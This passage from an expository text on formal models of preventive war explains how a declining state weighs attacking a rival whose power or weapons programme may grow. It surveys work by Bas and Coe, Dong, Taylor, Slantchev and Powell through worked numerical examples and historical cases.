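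The quality of D's intelligence, σ, does not appear in this formula. D's spies are as likely to miss a first-stage programme as a second-stage one, so finding nothing does not help D tell which stage R has reached. D learns only from the passing of time and the absence of a test. The more time R has had, the more likely it is to have passed the first stage. The absence of a test makes this less likely, because R might well have finished by now if it had.

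Which of the two wins out depends on which stage is harder, as the following estimates show, with ε at 0.3 throughout.

| Chance λ of passing the second stage | After 1 silent period | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28% | 77% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 65% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 22% | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 38% | 42% | 43% |

In each period a fraction ε of first-stage programmes moves to the second stage, and a fraction λ of second-stage programmes succeeds publicly. If the second stage is harder than the first, unfinished programmes accumulate there, and D eventually becomes almost certain that an R which has not tested a weapon is in the second stage. If the second stage is easier, programmes pass through it quickly, so many of those that have not succeeded are still in the first stage. D's estimate of the probability that R is in the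 second stage then levels off at ε(1 − λ) / [λ(1 − ε)].

D may then never become suspicious enough to attack. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the weapon would lower D's chance of victory only to 0.75. D would attack if it found the programme in the second stage, but at a suspicion of 43 per cent it would prefer to wait, however long the silence lasted.

The levelling-off depends on the assumption that R cannot hide a success, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe note that nobody knows for certain what year Israel or Pakistan acquired the bomb. If R could keep a finished weapon secret, the absence of a test would not reassure D. After ten periods without a test, D would put the chance that R had passed at least the first stage at 97 per cent, whatever the value of λ.

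### How the waiting ends

In the main example, with λ at 0.1 and *p*′ at 0.5, let σ be 0.3. When D has just learned that R is in the first stage, it puts the chance that R will succeed in the coming period at 3.0 per cent. This rises to 4.9 per cent after one silent period and to 6.3 per cent after two, which is above the dividing line of 5.6 per cent. The dividing line does not account for the possibility that the next report may show R still in the first stage, which gives D a reason to wait. With σ at 0.3 this reason is too weak to change the decision, and D attacks after two silent periods.

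The rivalry can then take four courses, and luck alone decides among them.

R may pass both stages before D has cause for alarm. This surprise success happens in 9 per cent of rivalries in the example, and Coe compares it to the Soviet programme of 1945–49.

In 25 per cent of rivalries, D learns that R has reached the second stage and attacks on discovery. Coe's examples are Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They fit imperfectly, because the appendix to the published article counts both programmes as still in the first stage. Neither country had finished a suitable reactor.

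In the other 66 per cent, D hears nothing and attacks on suspicion. More than half of these attacks, or 35 per cent of all rivalries, hit a programme still in the first stage. These mistaken attacks differ from those under hidden arming because D is right that R wants the weapon and is working on it, but wrong about its progress. Coe tentatively suggests that Egypt's behaviour towards Israel in the 1960s fits this pattern, although Israel struck first in the 1967 war.

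In the fourth course, new information ends a crisis before D attacks. D has gone one period without information and would attack after a second, but it learns that R is still in the first stage. Its suspicion drops back to zero, and the wait starts again and eventually ends in one of the other three ways. About 13 per cent of rivalries in the example go through at least one such crisis. Coe has in mind Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that the suspected programmes were rudimentary.

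Two countries with the same technology, facing the same enemy, could therefore end up very differently. Coe concludes that much of the change in such rivalries over time, and perhaps much of the difference between countries, comes from chance. This resembles Gartzke's objection that bargaining models explain the risk of war rather than particular wars, but Coe's argument also suggests what evidence to look for, since historians can in principle find out when breakthroughs happened and when they were discovered.

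In the model, D's reports are never wrong. Coe argues that relaxing this assumption would change less than one might expect. If a report of slow progress could be false, it would lower D's suspicion without removing it, and crises would subside more gradually. If a report of rapid progress could be false, D might wait for a second one before attacking. Mistaken attacks would be more common in both cases.

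### Better intelligence and faster programmes

No general formula gives the number of silent periods that D will tolerate, so Coe and Bas computed it for many combinations of values. They took a period to last between three months and a year. They varied σ, ε and λ from 0.1 to 0.5, each side's cost of war from 0.01 to 0.05 per period, and the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.999. D's chance of victory ranged from 0.7 to 0.999 before its rival has the weapon, and from 0.5 upwards afterwards. They found it hard to believe that American intelligence would learn a programme's stage more often than once every two years or less often than once every ten.

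Their most surprising result is that when intelligence is poor, improving it slightly can make R more likely to get the weapon. The running example shows this.

| Chance σ that D learns the stage | Silent periods before D attacks | R succeeds | D attacks a first-stage programme by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 13% | 2% |
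| 1 | never silent | 10% | 0% |

When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, D waits through no more silent periods than before, but it learns more often that R is still in the first stage, and each such report gives R extra time. At 0.5, the chance of news is valuable enough that D waits through another silent period. Above 0.5, better intelligence mainly helps D catch more programmes in the second stage, so R succeeds less often. Even with perfect intelligence, R succeeds 10 per cent of the time, by passing both stages within a single period. This is more often than when D has almost no intelligence and attacks early.

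*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), a *Chicago Policy Review* summary of the published article, attributes this to D's complacency. In the model, however, D waits deliberately and benefits from doing so. Watching is worth 0.09 more to D than attacking at the outset when σ is 0.1, and 0.19 more when σ is 1, because D fights fewer unnecessary wars. The rate at which rivals succeed is therefore a poor measure of the value of intelligence to D. In the dissertation, Coe calls better intelligence "an unalloyed good" for the United States.

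A faster programme can also be bad for R. If ε rises from 0.30 to 0.32, D still waits for two silent periods, and R's chance of success rises from 9.3 to 9.6 per cent. If ε rises to 0.5, D attacks after one silent period, R's chance of success falls to 6 per cent, and the share of rivalries that end in a mistaken attack grows from 35 to 41 per cent. If λ doubles to 0.2 instead, D attacks at the start. A country that accepts foreign help with its programme may thus bring on the attack that ends it. By the same reasoning, export controls that slow a programme can reassure D enough that it waits and the programme succeeds. Missile defences can have the same effect, because they reduce what D would lose if R got the weapon.

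Bas and Coe keep these results in their 2016 article but state them more carefully. In the appendix, they show that better monitoring may raise R's chance of success only if both σ and the number of silent periods that D tolerates are low. Otherwise it generally lowers that chance. They also find that small increases in speed help R because D's waiting time stays the same, while large ones generally hurt it. An exception can arise when both stages are hard, and about equally so. Making the second stage easier can then lengthen D's wait, because the absence of a test becomes stronger evidence that R has not got past the first stage. They use "generally" for claims that rest on simulations rather than on a proof.

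These results apply to rivalries in which D is willing to fight over a second-stage programme, and in the running example D eventually attacks about nine times in ten. Actual attacks on nuclear programmes are much rarer. Either most governments find the costs of war too high relative to E, or they settle in some way that the example leaves out.

### When R can be paid to stop

The dissertation examines deals, which the published article sets aside. In a deal, D gives R a larger share of the stake and R stops work on the weapon. If R cheats, D notices with probability τ in each period, and the deal ends once D notices.

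A deal is possible only if there would be some danger of war without one. If D would tolerate the programme anyway, R's progress destroys nothing, so a deal would produce no gain for the two sides to share. D would then lose more by making any payment large enough to stop R than by letting R go ahead. Coe points out that D may reject such a deal even though it would prefer the deal to a war.

Now suppose that D has found R in the second stage and would attack if there were no deal. The most that D will pay R for stopping is the whole amount that peace saves, *c*D + *c*R per period. An R that cheats loses this payment if D notices, and it also gives the payment up if it succeeds, in exchange for the better terms that the weapon brings. R keeps to the deal only if

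[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (*c*D + *c*R) ≥ λ × (*p* − *p*′).

In the running example, with λ at 0.1, the deal holds if D notices cheating at least one time in three. With λ at 0.2, D must notice three times in four, and above 0.25 even perfect monitoring is not enough, because R is too likely to finish the weapon before D can react. If λ is below 0.056, D has nothing to threaten, because it would not go to war over the programme. Speeding up a slow programme can therefore make a deal possible, while speeding up a fast one can destroy it. Making war less damaging can also help or hurt, whereas better monitoring always helps. A less damaging war helps if D was previously unwilling to fight, but hurts if D was already willing, since there is then less to share.

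An early deal, made while R is still in the first stage, is backed by a weaker threat. If D catches R cheating, D goes back to watching and waiting, and an attack may be a long way off or may never come. The prospect of a later deal weakens this threat further. If λ is 0.1 and D notices cheating three times in four, a second-stage deal has to give R at least 0.10 of the stake per period, twice what R could get by fighting. If D discovers a second-stage programme, it would rather give R this share than attack, and R would rather accept it than fight. R can foresee this, so it has two reasons to break an early deal: the weapon itself and the better terms it can expect if D catches it in the second stage. Coe suggests that some governments may start weapons programmes mainly to get those better terms.

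D could restore the threat if it had a reason to attack even when a settlement would do it less harm. The dissertation's reason is reputation. The United States deals with many possible proliferators, and if it rewards one for cheating, the others may expect the same. Coe does not work out how strong this concern would have to be. The concern also does not make an attack easy to defend, because the government would have to explain why it fought a war when a settlement was on offer.

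Bas and Coe returned to the subject in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) and found that deals are most likely either early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when D believes the programme is near success, and unlikely in between. The late deal has to be more generous, even though D backs it with a harsher threat, immediate conflict instead of sanctions. If R expects a late deal, it refuses the early one and continues its programme. Bas and Coe report that the record of negotiations over nuclear programmes supports these predictions.

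### When R may be stalling

A side whose power is growing has reason to drag out negotiations, but talks also stall because ministers fall ill, governments change or officials obstruct one another. In *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, Dong (2023) models a declining side that sees the talks have stopped but cannot tell why.

R is either rising or static in this model. A rising R will become stronger if the talks run late, and it can delay them on purpose. A static R gains nothing from delay and wants a settlement now, because the status quo gives it less than its strength justifies. Even if R does not stall, an accident holds up the talks with probability α. After any delay, D can attack or wait.

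Dong's illustration sets α at 0.45, R's initial payoff from war at 0.35 and D's at 0.5. The status quo gives R 0.3, and the second stage of the game has four times the weight of the first. If we also assume that a delay would raise a rising R's payoff from war to 0.75, waiting is worth 0.66 to D when R is static and 0.34 when R is rising. Attacking is worth 0.5, so D attacks if it thinks R is more likely than not to be rising. A rising R always stalls, while a static R runs late 45 per cent of the time. If D initially put the chance of a rising R at 20 per cent, a delay raises this to 36 per cent, and D waits. If D started at 40 per cent, a delay raises this to 60 per cent, and D attacks. After a delay, D attacks if its initial estimate was above 31 per cent.

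If D could see the cause of each delay, it would tolerate accidents up to an initial suspicion of 50 per cent, and R would not dare to stall. Between 31 and 50 per cent, D's ignorance therefore leads to wars that would not otherwise happen. Below 31 per cent, Dong says that this ignorance "weakly" lowers the probability of war, but in equilibrium there is no war in that range either way. Power does shift more often when D cannot see the cause, because a rising R always gets its delay instead of needing an accident.

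Stalling can work less well the longer it goes on. In a version of the model with no fixed end, a stalling R completes its rise with probability γ in each period, and D can see when this happens. Each delay without a visible rise multiplies the odds that R is rising by (1 − γ)/α. If α is 0.45 and γ is 0.2, a D that initially sees a 10 per cent chance that R is rising raises its estimate to 16 per cent after one delay, 38 per cent after three and 53 per cent after four. Dong proves that D eventually attacks if α is smaller than 1 − γ. If α is larger, D becomes less suspicious with every delay, because a rival that was really growing would probably have shown it by now. An easy second stage has the same effect in Bas and Coe's model.

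Dong applies the model to two of Japan's negotiations. In 1903 Russia was slow to answer proposals about Manchuria, and its diplomats blamed procedure, illness in the imperial family and the Tsar's holidays. Japan put up with this for months, decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces there, and went to war in 1904. In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded ill health and had tea and cigarettes served through weeks of three-hour meetings, while his colleagues leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan believed that the European powers were too busy with their own war to intervene, so it did not suspect that China's position was improving. By May Britain and the United States objected strongly, and Japan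 dropped the harshest demands.

Both cases fit the model, but Dong chose them to illustrate it, so they do not test it. The model also applies even if Russia's delays were not deliberate. Japan saw only that another month had passed without an answer, and it could have reached the same decision if the Tsar had been away.

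## When neither side knows how far power will shift

Under shared uncertainty, R's leaders don't know how far power will shift either. A new technology may transform R's army or fall short of expectations, and neither side finds out which until it is in use. In the simplest model, D's decision to attack depends on the average shift it expects. If that average stays the same, a wider spread of possible outcomes makes D neither more nor less willing to attack.

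### Why only the average counts

Take the two-period example in which D's chance of winning a war today is 0.9. Suppose that its chance next period will be 0.3 with probability *x*, because R's investment has paid off, and will otherwise stay at 0.9. Neither side learns which until just before the second bargain. War now is still worth 1.615 to D, and peace is worth

1 + 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.6*x*) = 1.855 − 0.54*x*.

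D attacks once *x* exceeds 0.24/0.54, or about 44 per cent. At that threshold, D's average later chance of winning is 0.63, the same cutoff as when both sides can see the shift. R would not have risen in 56 per cent of these cases, so more than half of the attacks at the threshold are mistaken.

The spread makes no difference because D's later share of the stake is always its chance of victory plus 0.05. A certain fall to 0.64 is therefore worth as much to D as an even gamble between 0.38 and 0.90. This equivalence fails easily, and much of the disagreement about whether uncertainty is dangerous comes from differences in how it fails across models.

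### The value of waiting

In the calculation above, D learns the truth only when R's new power is already in place. States often learn earlier, for example when trials show what a weapon can do before the army has many of them. Suppose there is an extra period at the start, and both sides learn at the beginning of the second period whether R's power will grow in the third. D then never attacks in the first period, because its odds will still be 0.9 in the second, when it will know whether it needs to fight. It attacks only rivals that are about to rise, so it makes no mistaken attacks.

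D can do better by waiting even if it loses some of its advantage. If a rising R would reduce D's chance of winning to 0.8 by the second period, D attacks at the outset only when it is at least 94 per cent sure that R is rising. D waits mostly because it prefers one more period of peace before fighting, and only partly because it might learn more about R. Even if it expected no news, it would hold off until it was 88 per cent sure.

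Early news about whether R will rise can lead to fewer wars or more, depending on how likely the rise is. In 100 rivalries where R has a 60 per cent chance of rising, D attacks in all 100 without news and in only 60 with it. If the chance is 30 per cent, D attacks in none without news and in 30 with it. In this second example, R gives up the whole stake for a period in every rivalry when there is no news, which is enough to make up for D's average loss. Once both sides know that R is going to rise, even the whole stake cannot make up for what D will lose, so D attacks in those 30 rivalries. If R's chance of rising is below about 14 per cent, D would be better off without the news.

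Uncertainty about a rival's future leaders can also make waiting worthwhile. The World (2021) describes an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub about a state that has to spend heavily on arms to keep the peace with a rival. If the rival is about to change leaders and nobody knows what the successor will want, the state does better to keep spending. A friendlier successor would let both sides cut their spending, and if the successor is no friendlier, the arms will still be useful in a later war.

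Suppose the arms cost 1.2 a year, a war to end the rivalry would cost 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. With no prospect of change, peace costs 12 in the long run, so war is cheaper. But a 3 per cent chance that next year's leader will make the arms unnecessary is enough to justify paying for them for another year. Schub tests the argument by comparing military spending and leadership turnover rates with the outbreak of wars. The argument assumes that a later war would go no worse than an early one, which a declining side cannot count on.

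D may have other costly ways to avoid fighting. In the model from *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), it can keep a trade barrier in place. The barrier does not slow R's rise, but it shrinks the resources the two sides divide, which may give D less reason to start a preventive war.

### How much R can give up now

In these examples, the two sides have a reason to fight only because R cannot give up more than the whole first-period stake. If R has a 60 per cent chance of rising, getting the whole stake still leaves D 0.084 short of what it would get from war. R could borrow that amount and give it to D. A lender with the same discount factor who collected only if R rose would want about 0.16 in return, which R could repay from the extra 0.60 that a rise would bring it. The remaining difficulty is whether the lender could make R repay the loan.

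The limit matters more when D is already far ahead, because R then has little left to concede. Schub argues in *Unfair Fights* that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive war more likely, since a smaller shift is enough to undermine bargaining. He reports that his statistical tests support this. The two-period example shows the same pattern.

| D's chance of victory today | Smallest known fall that leads D to attack | Chance of a fall to 0.3 that leads D to attack | Mistaken share of attacks at that margin |
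|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | D never attacks | no attacks |

A dominant D therefore needs less evidence before it attacks, and more of its attacks at the margin are mistaken.

A similar limit in the second period makes D's decision depend on the spread of its possible later chances of winning a war, as well as on their average. R's investment might fail so badly that D becomes certain to win. D gains less from this than the average suggests, because it cannot take more than everything in dispute. If D's later chance of winning will be either 0.3 or 1, it attacks once the average falls below 0.66, although it would accept a known fall to 0.64.

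### Risk aversion, and an R that knows more

A risk-averse D puts less value on a gamble than on its average outcome. Suppose that D values each share of the stake at its square root, so that half the stake is worth about 0.71 to it instead of 0.5. This risk aversion makes D slower to attack a rival with an uncertain future. It attacks only once *x* exceeds 76 per cent, because a war in which the winner takes everything is a bigger gamble than peace. Uncertainty about the shift still makes peace slightly less attractive. This D would accept a known fall to 0.42, but it would accept the gamble between 0.3 and 0.9 only if the average were at least 0.44.

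Now suppose that D is again risk-neutral, but that R knows whether it will rise. An R that does not know will give up the whole first-period stake as long as its chance of rising is above about 9 per cent, because it may be much stronger later. An R that knows it will not rise will fight if it is left less than 0.05. D cannot tell which R it faces, so it has to leave every R that much, which makes peace less attractive to D. D therefore attacks once *x* exceeds 35 per cent, rather than the 44 per cent that applies when R is as ignorant as D.

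### Forecasting power from the past

Standard models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how power will shift. Bas and Schub drop this assumption in *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017). In their model, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep updating these estimates. The model also includes the uncertainty around the estimates. Bas and Schub find that commitment problems still cause wars, but that models with known shifts predict too many wars. Their statistical tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model.

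An apparent window of opportunity opens when the balance of power suddenly favours one side, which may be tempted to use its advantage while it lasts. The two-period example shows why this temptation may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a shock has just raised D's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.9. If D knows that its chance will fall back to 0.6, it attacks, because 0.6 is below the dividing line of 0.63. But an unexpected advantage may also last longer than expected. If D sees even a 12 per cent chance that the gain is permanent, its average later chance of victory rises above 0.63, and it keeps the peace.

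In this illustration, D still acts on its average forecast. Uncertainty keeps the peace because it moves that forecast closer to the present balance, but forecasts based on the past could also move further from it. If R has gained ground for ten years, D may expect it to keep gaining and attack just as R's growth is about to stop. Whether such forecasts prevent more wars than they cause depends on how power usually behaves after a shock or a long trend, which theory alone cannot settle.

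Evidence is hard to collect because the theory concerns the shifts in power that leaders expected. Bell and Johnson note in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) that measures of observed power do not capture these expectations. A researcher who uses the shifts that later took place will treat many surprises as if leaders had foreseen them. If those surprises did not lead to war, the theory will seem to have predicted wars that never happened, although leaders who did not foresee the shifts had no reason to start them.

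### A bargain that nobody can reopen

Uncertainty is much more dangerous in the model by Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*. A government offers a rebel group a share of the country's resources. A shock then raises or lowers the rebels' military strength. Both sides see the shock, and each decides whether to accept the original offer or fight. The winner takes everything, but war leaves only a fraction α of the resources. Neither side has private information at any point. With arms of *y*G for the government and *y*R for the rebels, and a shock of ε, the government wins with probability

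*e*^(*y*G) / [*e*^(*y*G) + *e*^(*y*R + ε)].

For an offer to keep the peace whatever happens, the rebels must be willing to accept it when they are at their strongest, and the government must be willing to honour it when they are at their weakest. Each side therefore needs at least α times its best possible chance of winning. The resources add up to 1, so such an offer exists only if

α × (the government's best chance + the rebels' best chance) ≤ 1.

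If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys 30 per cent of the resources, no offer can guarantee peace once a shock could lift either side's chance of winning above 71 per cent. For a closer comparison with D, suppose the government starts with a 90 per cent chance of winning and war destroys 10 per cent of the resources. Then no offer can guarantee peace once the government's chance could turn out to be anywhere between 83 and 94 per cent. In the two-period example, D could accept a wider gamble, between 30 and 90 per cent, as long as the bad outcome was not too likely.

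Taylor also shows that a government may choose to risk war even when it could still guarantee peace. If shocks of every size within the range are equally likely, the 90 per cent example works out as follows.

| Range of the government's chance of winning | Share offered to the rebels | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for certain | 9.0% | 0% |
| 85.3% to 93.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 84.5% to 93.7% | 12.9% | 9% |
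| 83.2% to 94.3% | 12.2% | 21% |

In the first two rows, the government offers enough to satisfy the rebels at their strongest, so a little uncertainty gets them a better offer. Beyond the second row, that would mean conceding too much, so the government offers less and risks that the rebels will turn out strong enough to reject it. The government's average chance of winning stays between 89.6 and 90 per cent throughout, so a larger expected shift in power cannot explain the growing risk of war.

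Taylor proves that once the government has begun to take this risk, more uncertainty means more war and a greater total loss. Monitoring the rebels' strength is therefore valuable only until uncertainty falls to the level at which the government will guarantee peace. Further monitoring affects how much the rebels receive but not whether there is a war. In some cases, the government risks war only when it has no way to guarantee peace. Taylor's formulas imply that the evenly matched example is one of these cases.

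Taylor's result differs from the average rule mainly because the shock comes after the offer and the two sides cannot bargain again. If the government could make a new offer after seeing the shock, it would give the rebels exactly what fighting was worth to them, and the 21 per cent chance of war would fall to zero. Taylor recognises that the lack of renegotiation helps cause the fighting. The two-period example would have the same problem if D and R had to fix the second-period split in advance. R would fight rather than accept less than 0.65 if it had risen, and D would fight rather than accept less than 0.85 if R had not. The stake is only 1, so no split could prevent war in both cases.

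The wars in Taylor's model are also not preventive. The government and the rebels meet only once, so neither fights to stop the other from growing later. War breaks out after the shift, when the rebels find they are stronger than the offer allowed for. "Uncertainty" also means different things in the two studies. Bas and Schub compare states that must forecast with states that know the future, while Taylor compares a wide range of possible shocks with a narrow one.

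Taylor defends ruling out renegotiation by arguing that peace talks can be hard to arrange and that leaders may lose face by making concessions. The Nigerian Civil War lasted three years without a ceasefire, despite international efforts to arrange one. Assuming no renegotiation is reasonable for a government facing loosely organised militias, but less so for two governments that can talk whenever they like. For such governments, the expected shift in power is the better guide to the danger of attack, unless they have committed to terms, such as a border or a treaty, that would take longer to renegotiate than power takes to shift.

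## Why the declining side may concede too much or too little

In Taylor's model, the government offers the rebels too little because nobody can foresee how strong they will be. When strength is hidden, by contrast, the rival knows how strong it is and only the declining side has to guess. The declining side may offer a strong rival too little and end up in a war, or concede more to a weak rival than it could have won by fighting.

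### The choice between two offers

Suppose a strong R could get 0.35 of the stake by fighting and a weak R could get 0.05. The gap between them, Δ, is 0.30. D can offer 0.35, which either kind of R accepts, or 0.05, which a weak R accepts but a strong R fights over. Any offer in between is worse for D than 0.05, because a strong R would still fight and a weak R would have accepted less.

Let π be the chance that R is strong. A generous offer wastes Δ whenever R is weak, so it costs D (1 − π)Δ on average compared with knowing the truth. A small offer leads to war whenever R is strong. That costs D the whole of C, because D makes the offers and would otherwise have kept everything that peace saves. The average cost of a small offer is therefore πC, and D prefers the generous offer when πC > (1 − π)Δ, or

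π > Δ / (Δ + C).

If war destroys 0.1, D makes the generous offer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure that R is strong. If war destroys 0.6, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Suppose R is equally likely to be strong or weak. In the first case, D makes the small offer and fights half the time. In the second, D makes the generous offer, which avoids war but concedes more than necessary half the time. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, calls this the risk-return trade-off and counts it among the most prominent explanations of war under private information.

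Conceding too much moves part of the stake from D to R and destroys nothing, whereas a refused offer leads to a war that destroys C. Better intelligence can therefore help D and still cause wars. Suppose that R is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that D receives a report on R's strength that is right nine times in ten. D follows the report, fights in 5 per cent of cases and concedes too much in another 5 per cent. If war destroys little, the report cuts the risk of war from 50 per cent to 5. If war destroys a great deal, the report raises the risk from zero to 5 per cent, because D sometimes trusts a mistaken report of weakness. D still gains, because its average loss from not knowing R's strength falls from 0.15 to 0.045.

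The rule leaves out Coe's concern that a generous offer can damage D's reputation when other possible rivals are watching. Suppose this damage lowers D's payoff by a further 0.05 whenever it is generous. The suspicion required for a generous offer then rises from 75 to 88 per cent when C is 0.1, but only from 33 to 39 per cent when C is 0.6. Once the loss of reputation is as large as C, D never makes the generous offer.

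### The price of keeping a rival unarmed

D may concede more than R's present strength warrants to persuade R not to become stronger, so such a concession is not always too large. In the long version of the hidden-arming game, D and R fall into a pattern of secret arming and occasional attacks if D concedes nothing. In the appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro work out when regular concessions could prevent this.

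Under such a bargain, D gives R an extra amount *m* in every period in which it finds no evidence of arming. If D does find evidence, it attacks, and the payments end for good. An R that cheats pays the cost of arming, *k*. With probability *s* it is caught and loses both the arms and the payments. Otherwise it collects *m* once more and then bargains from its new strength for ever, which is worth an extra *g* per period. R keeps to the bargain if

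*m* ≥ [(1 − *s*)δ*g* − (1 − δ)*k*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)δ].

In the running example, δ is 0.9, *k* is 0.05 and E is 0.30. Because the gain is permanent, an E of 0.30 corresponds to a *g* of 0.033 per period.

| Detection rate *s* | Payment R needs, as a share of each period's stake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 5/6 or higher | nothing |

The declining side must concede more to keep its rival from arming when detection is worse, because secret arming is more likely to succeed and a rival that cheats is less likely to lose the concessions. If the declining side cannot detect arming at all, it must concede most of what the rival would have gained from the weapons.

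D has its own temptation to break the bargain. It could keep the money and go back to controlling R by force. The most it will pay is therefore the cost of an attack averaged over the periods for which an attack disarms R, and discounted by one period:

δ(1 − δ)C / (1 − δ^(*N*+1)).

With C at 0.10, this comes to 2.6 per cent of the stake if an attack disarms R for three periods and 1.3 per cent if it disarms R for ten. At a detection rate of 0.5 the bargain is possible in both cases, but at 0.25 D is willing to concede enough only if the attack is the less effective one. A more effective attack can therefore make a peaceful bargain impossible, because it gives D a better alternative.

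A credible threat of attack reduces what D must concede to keep R unarmed. If an attack would disarm R for only two periods, D would rather live with an armed rival than keep attacking. An R caught arming would then lose its payments but keep its weapons. At a detection rate of 0.5, R would demand 2.6 per cent of the stake to stay unarmed, compared with 1.1 per cent when the threat is credible.

In many repeated games, patience helps people keep agreements, since those who care about the future have more to lose by cheating. Here it may not help, because a patient R also gives more weight to a permanent gain in power and less to the one-off cost of arming. As δ approaches 1, the payment R needs approaches (1 − *s*)*g*, while the most that D will pay approaches C/(*N* + 1). Suppose the detection rate is 0.5 and an attack lasts ten periods. Making both states more patient by raising δ from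 0.9 to 0.99, with *g* unchanged, raises the payment R needs from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of the stake. The most D will pay falls from 1.3 to 0.9 per cent, so the two states can no longer reach a bargain.

When the bargain works, D pays an unarmed R more than R could win in a war. To an outsider, this looks the same as overpayment unless they know whether R would have armed without the money.

### Giving ground to gain time or learn a rival's aims

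D may also concede because it does not know how much R wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models a declining state that faces a rising state with either limited or unlimited aims. D is uncertain about R's resolve, not its strength. D would rather satisfy limited demands than go to war over them. If R's demands are unlimited, D would rather fight soon, because it is getting weaker. Standing firm earlier gives D a better position in any war that follows, but makes it more likely that the war was unnecessary. Powell finds that D generally makes a series of concessions.

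An example with invented numbers shows why D might keep conceding after one concession fails. Suppose that war is worth 0.6 to D now, 0.5 after one concession and 0.4 after two, while peace is worth 0.8 after one concession and 0.7 after two. There is a 40 per cent chance that one concession will satisfy R, a 30 per cent chance that it will take two, and a 30 per cent chance that nothing will.

If R makes another demand after the first concession, the chance that it is insatiable rises from 30 to 50 per cent. A further concession is still worth 0.55 to D on average, compared with 0.5 for war, so D concedes again. Taking these later choices into account, the opening concession is worth 0.65, which is also better than fighting at once. In three cases out of ten, D ends up in a war worth only 0.4 to it when it could have fought one worth 0.6. Historians will criticize D for these cases, but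 if D had fought at the outset, seven wars in ten would have been against rivals it could have satisfied.

The policy depends on how quickly D is declining. If war were worth only 0.3 to D after one concession and nothing after two, D would still prefer a second concession to war, because conceding would be worth 0.35 on average. But the first concession would be worth only 0.53, less than war at the start, so D would fight immediately.

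The same trade-off appears in current policy debates. Graefrath (2026), in *Accommodation*, urges the United States to consider concessions to rival powers on issues that are vital to the rival but of limited strategic importance to Washington, when the rival's aims are probably limited. Graefrath thinks China's ambitions are unlikely to extend beyond Taiwan. In Powell's terms, this means R is unlikely to be insatiable. If that judgement is wrong, the case for conceding weakens quickly.

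A government may also make concessions even though it expects to fight eventually. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, defines appeasement as a strategy of sustained, asymmetrical concessions meant to avoid war "at least in the short term". It rejects the traditional view that British appeasement was a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler's grievances. On the buying-time view, D concedes now so that it can rearm before a confrontation. If a concession of 0.05 lets D raise its later chance of victory by 0.10, D gains from the exchange, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the improvement is worth 0.09 today.

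That calculation concerns the balance between the two sides, and R can also use the time to grow stronger. Pischedda argues in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* that Germany extended its military lead over Britain during the time Britain hoped to gain through concessions. Pischedda suggests that British leaders may have concentrated on their own rearmament and given too little attention to Germany's. If so, the reasoning behind the concessions was sound, but they were a mistake because British leaders underestimated how much Germany's strength would grow, not how strong it already was.

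### Looking stronger or weaker than one is

In the two-offer model, R wants D to think it is strong whether or not it is, because D then makes the generous offer. Slantchev shows that a strong state may instead choose to look weak, because an opponent that underrates it will prepare badly for war.

Power does not grow in Slantchev's model, and the side that knows its own strength, R, makes the demand. If the other side, D, refuses, war follows, but D can first mobilise more forces. Suppose that a strong R would beat an unprepared D 80 per cent of the time and a mobilised D 60 per cent of the time. A weak R's chances are 30 and 25 per cent. War costs each side 0.05, and mobilising costs D another 0.08, so mobilising is worthwhile only against a strong R. D initially thinks the two kinds of R equally likely.

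Slantchev's formulas then imply that a weak R always demands 0.45 of the stake, while a strong R demands 0.73 three times out of four and 0.45 otherwise. The higher demand reveals that R is strong, and D refuses it 89 per cent of the time and mobilises. After a demand of 0.45, D puts the chance that R is strong at 20 per cent, just low enough for D not to mobilise. It refuses 40 per cent of the time (any rate between a third and a half would also work) and goes to war unprepared. A strong R expects 0.57 from either demand. Asking for less gets it a worse settlement if D accepts, but lets it fight an unprepared opponent if D refuses.

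D therefore cannot treat a modest demand as proof that R is weak, since a strong R may make one to appear weak. D's uncertainty benefits an R that really is weak. D would concede at most 0.35 to a rival it knew to be weak, but it will accept a demand for 0.45 from one that might be strong. The same demand can lead D to concede too much to a weak rival and prepare too little for a strong one.

A strong R feigns weakness less often when D mobilises more readily. If mobilising lowers D's payoff by 0.10 instead of 0.08, D needs to be more suspicious before it mobilises, and a strong R feigns weakness half the time instead of a quarter. A bigger advantage from surprise has the opposite effect. If a strong R would beat an unprepared D 85 per cent of the time, D mobilises on weaker evidence, and the share of strong Rs that feign weakness drops to 18 per cent.

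Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from occupying North Korea, and at one point indicated that it would accept South Korean troops north of the 38th parallel if the Americans stayed south of it. A visible build-up might have deterred the Americans, but China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea in secret. The men hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft were overhead. In late November, American commanders estimated that they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, but the Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

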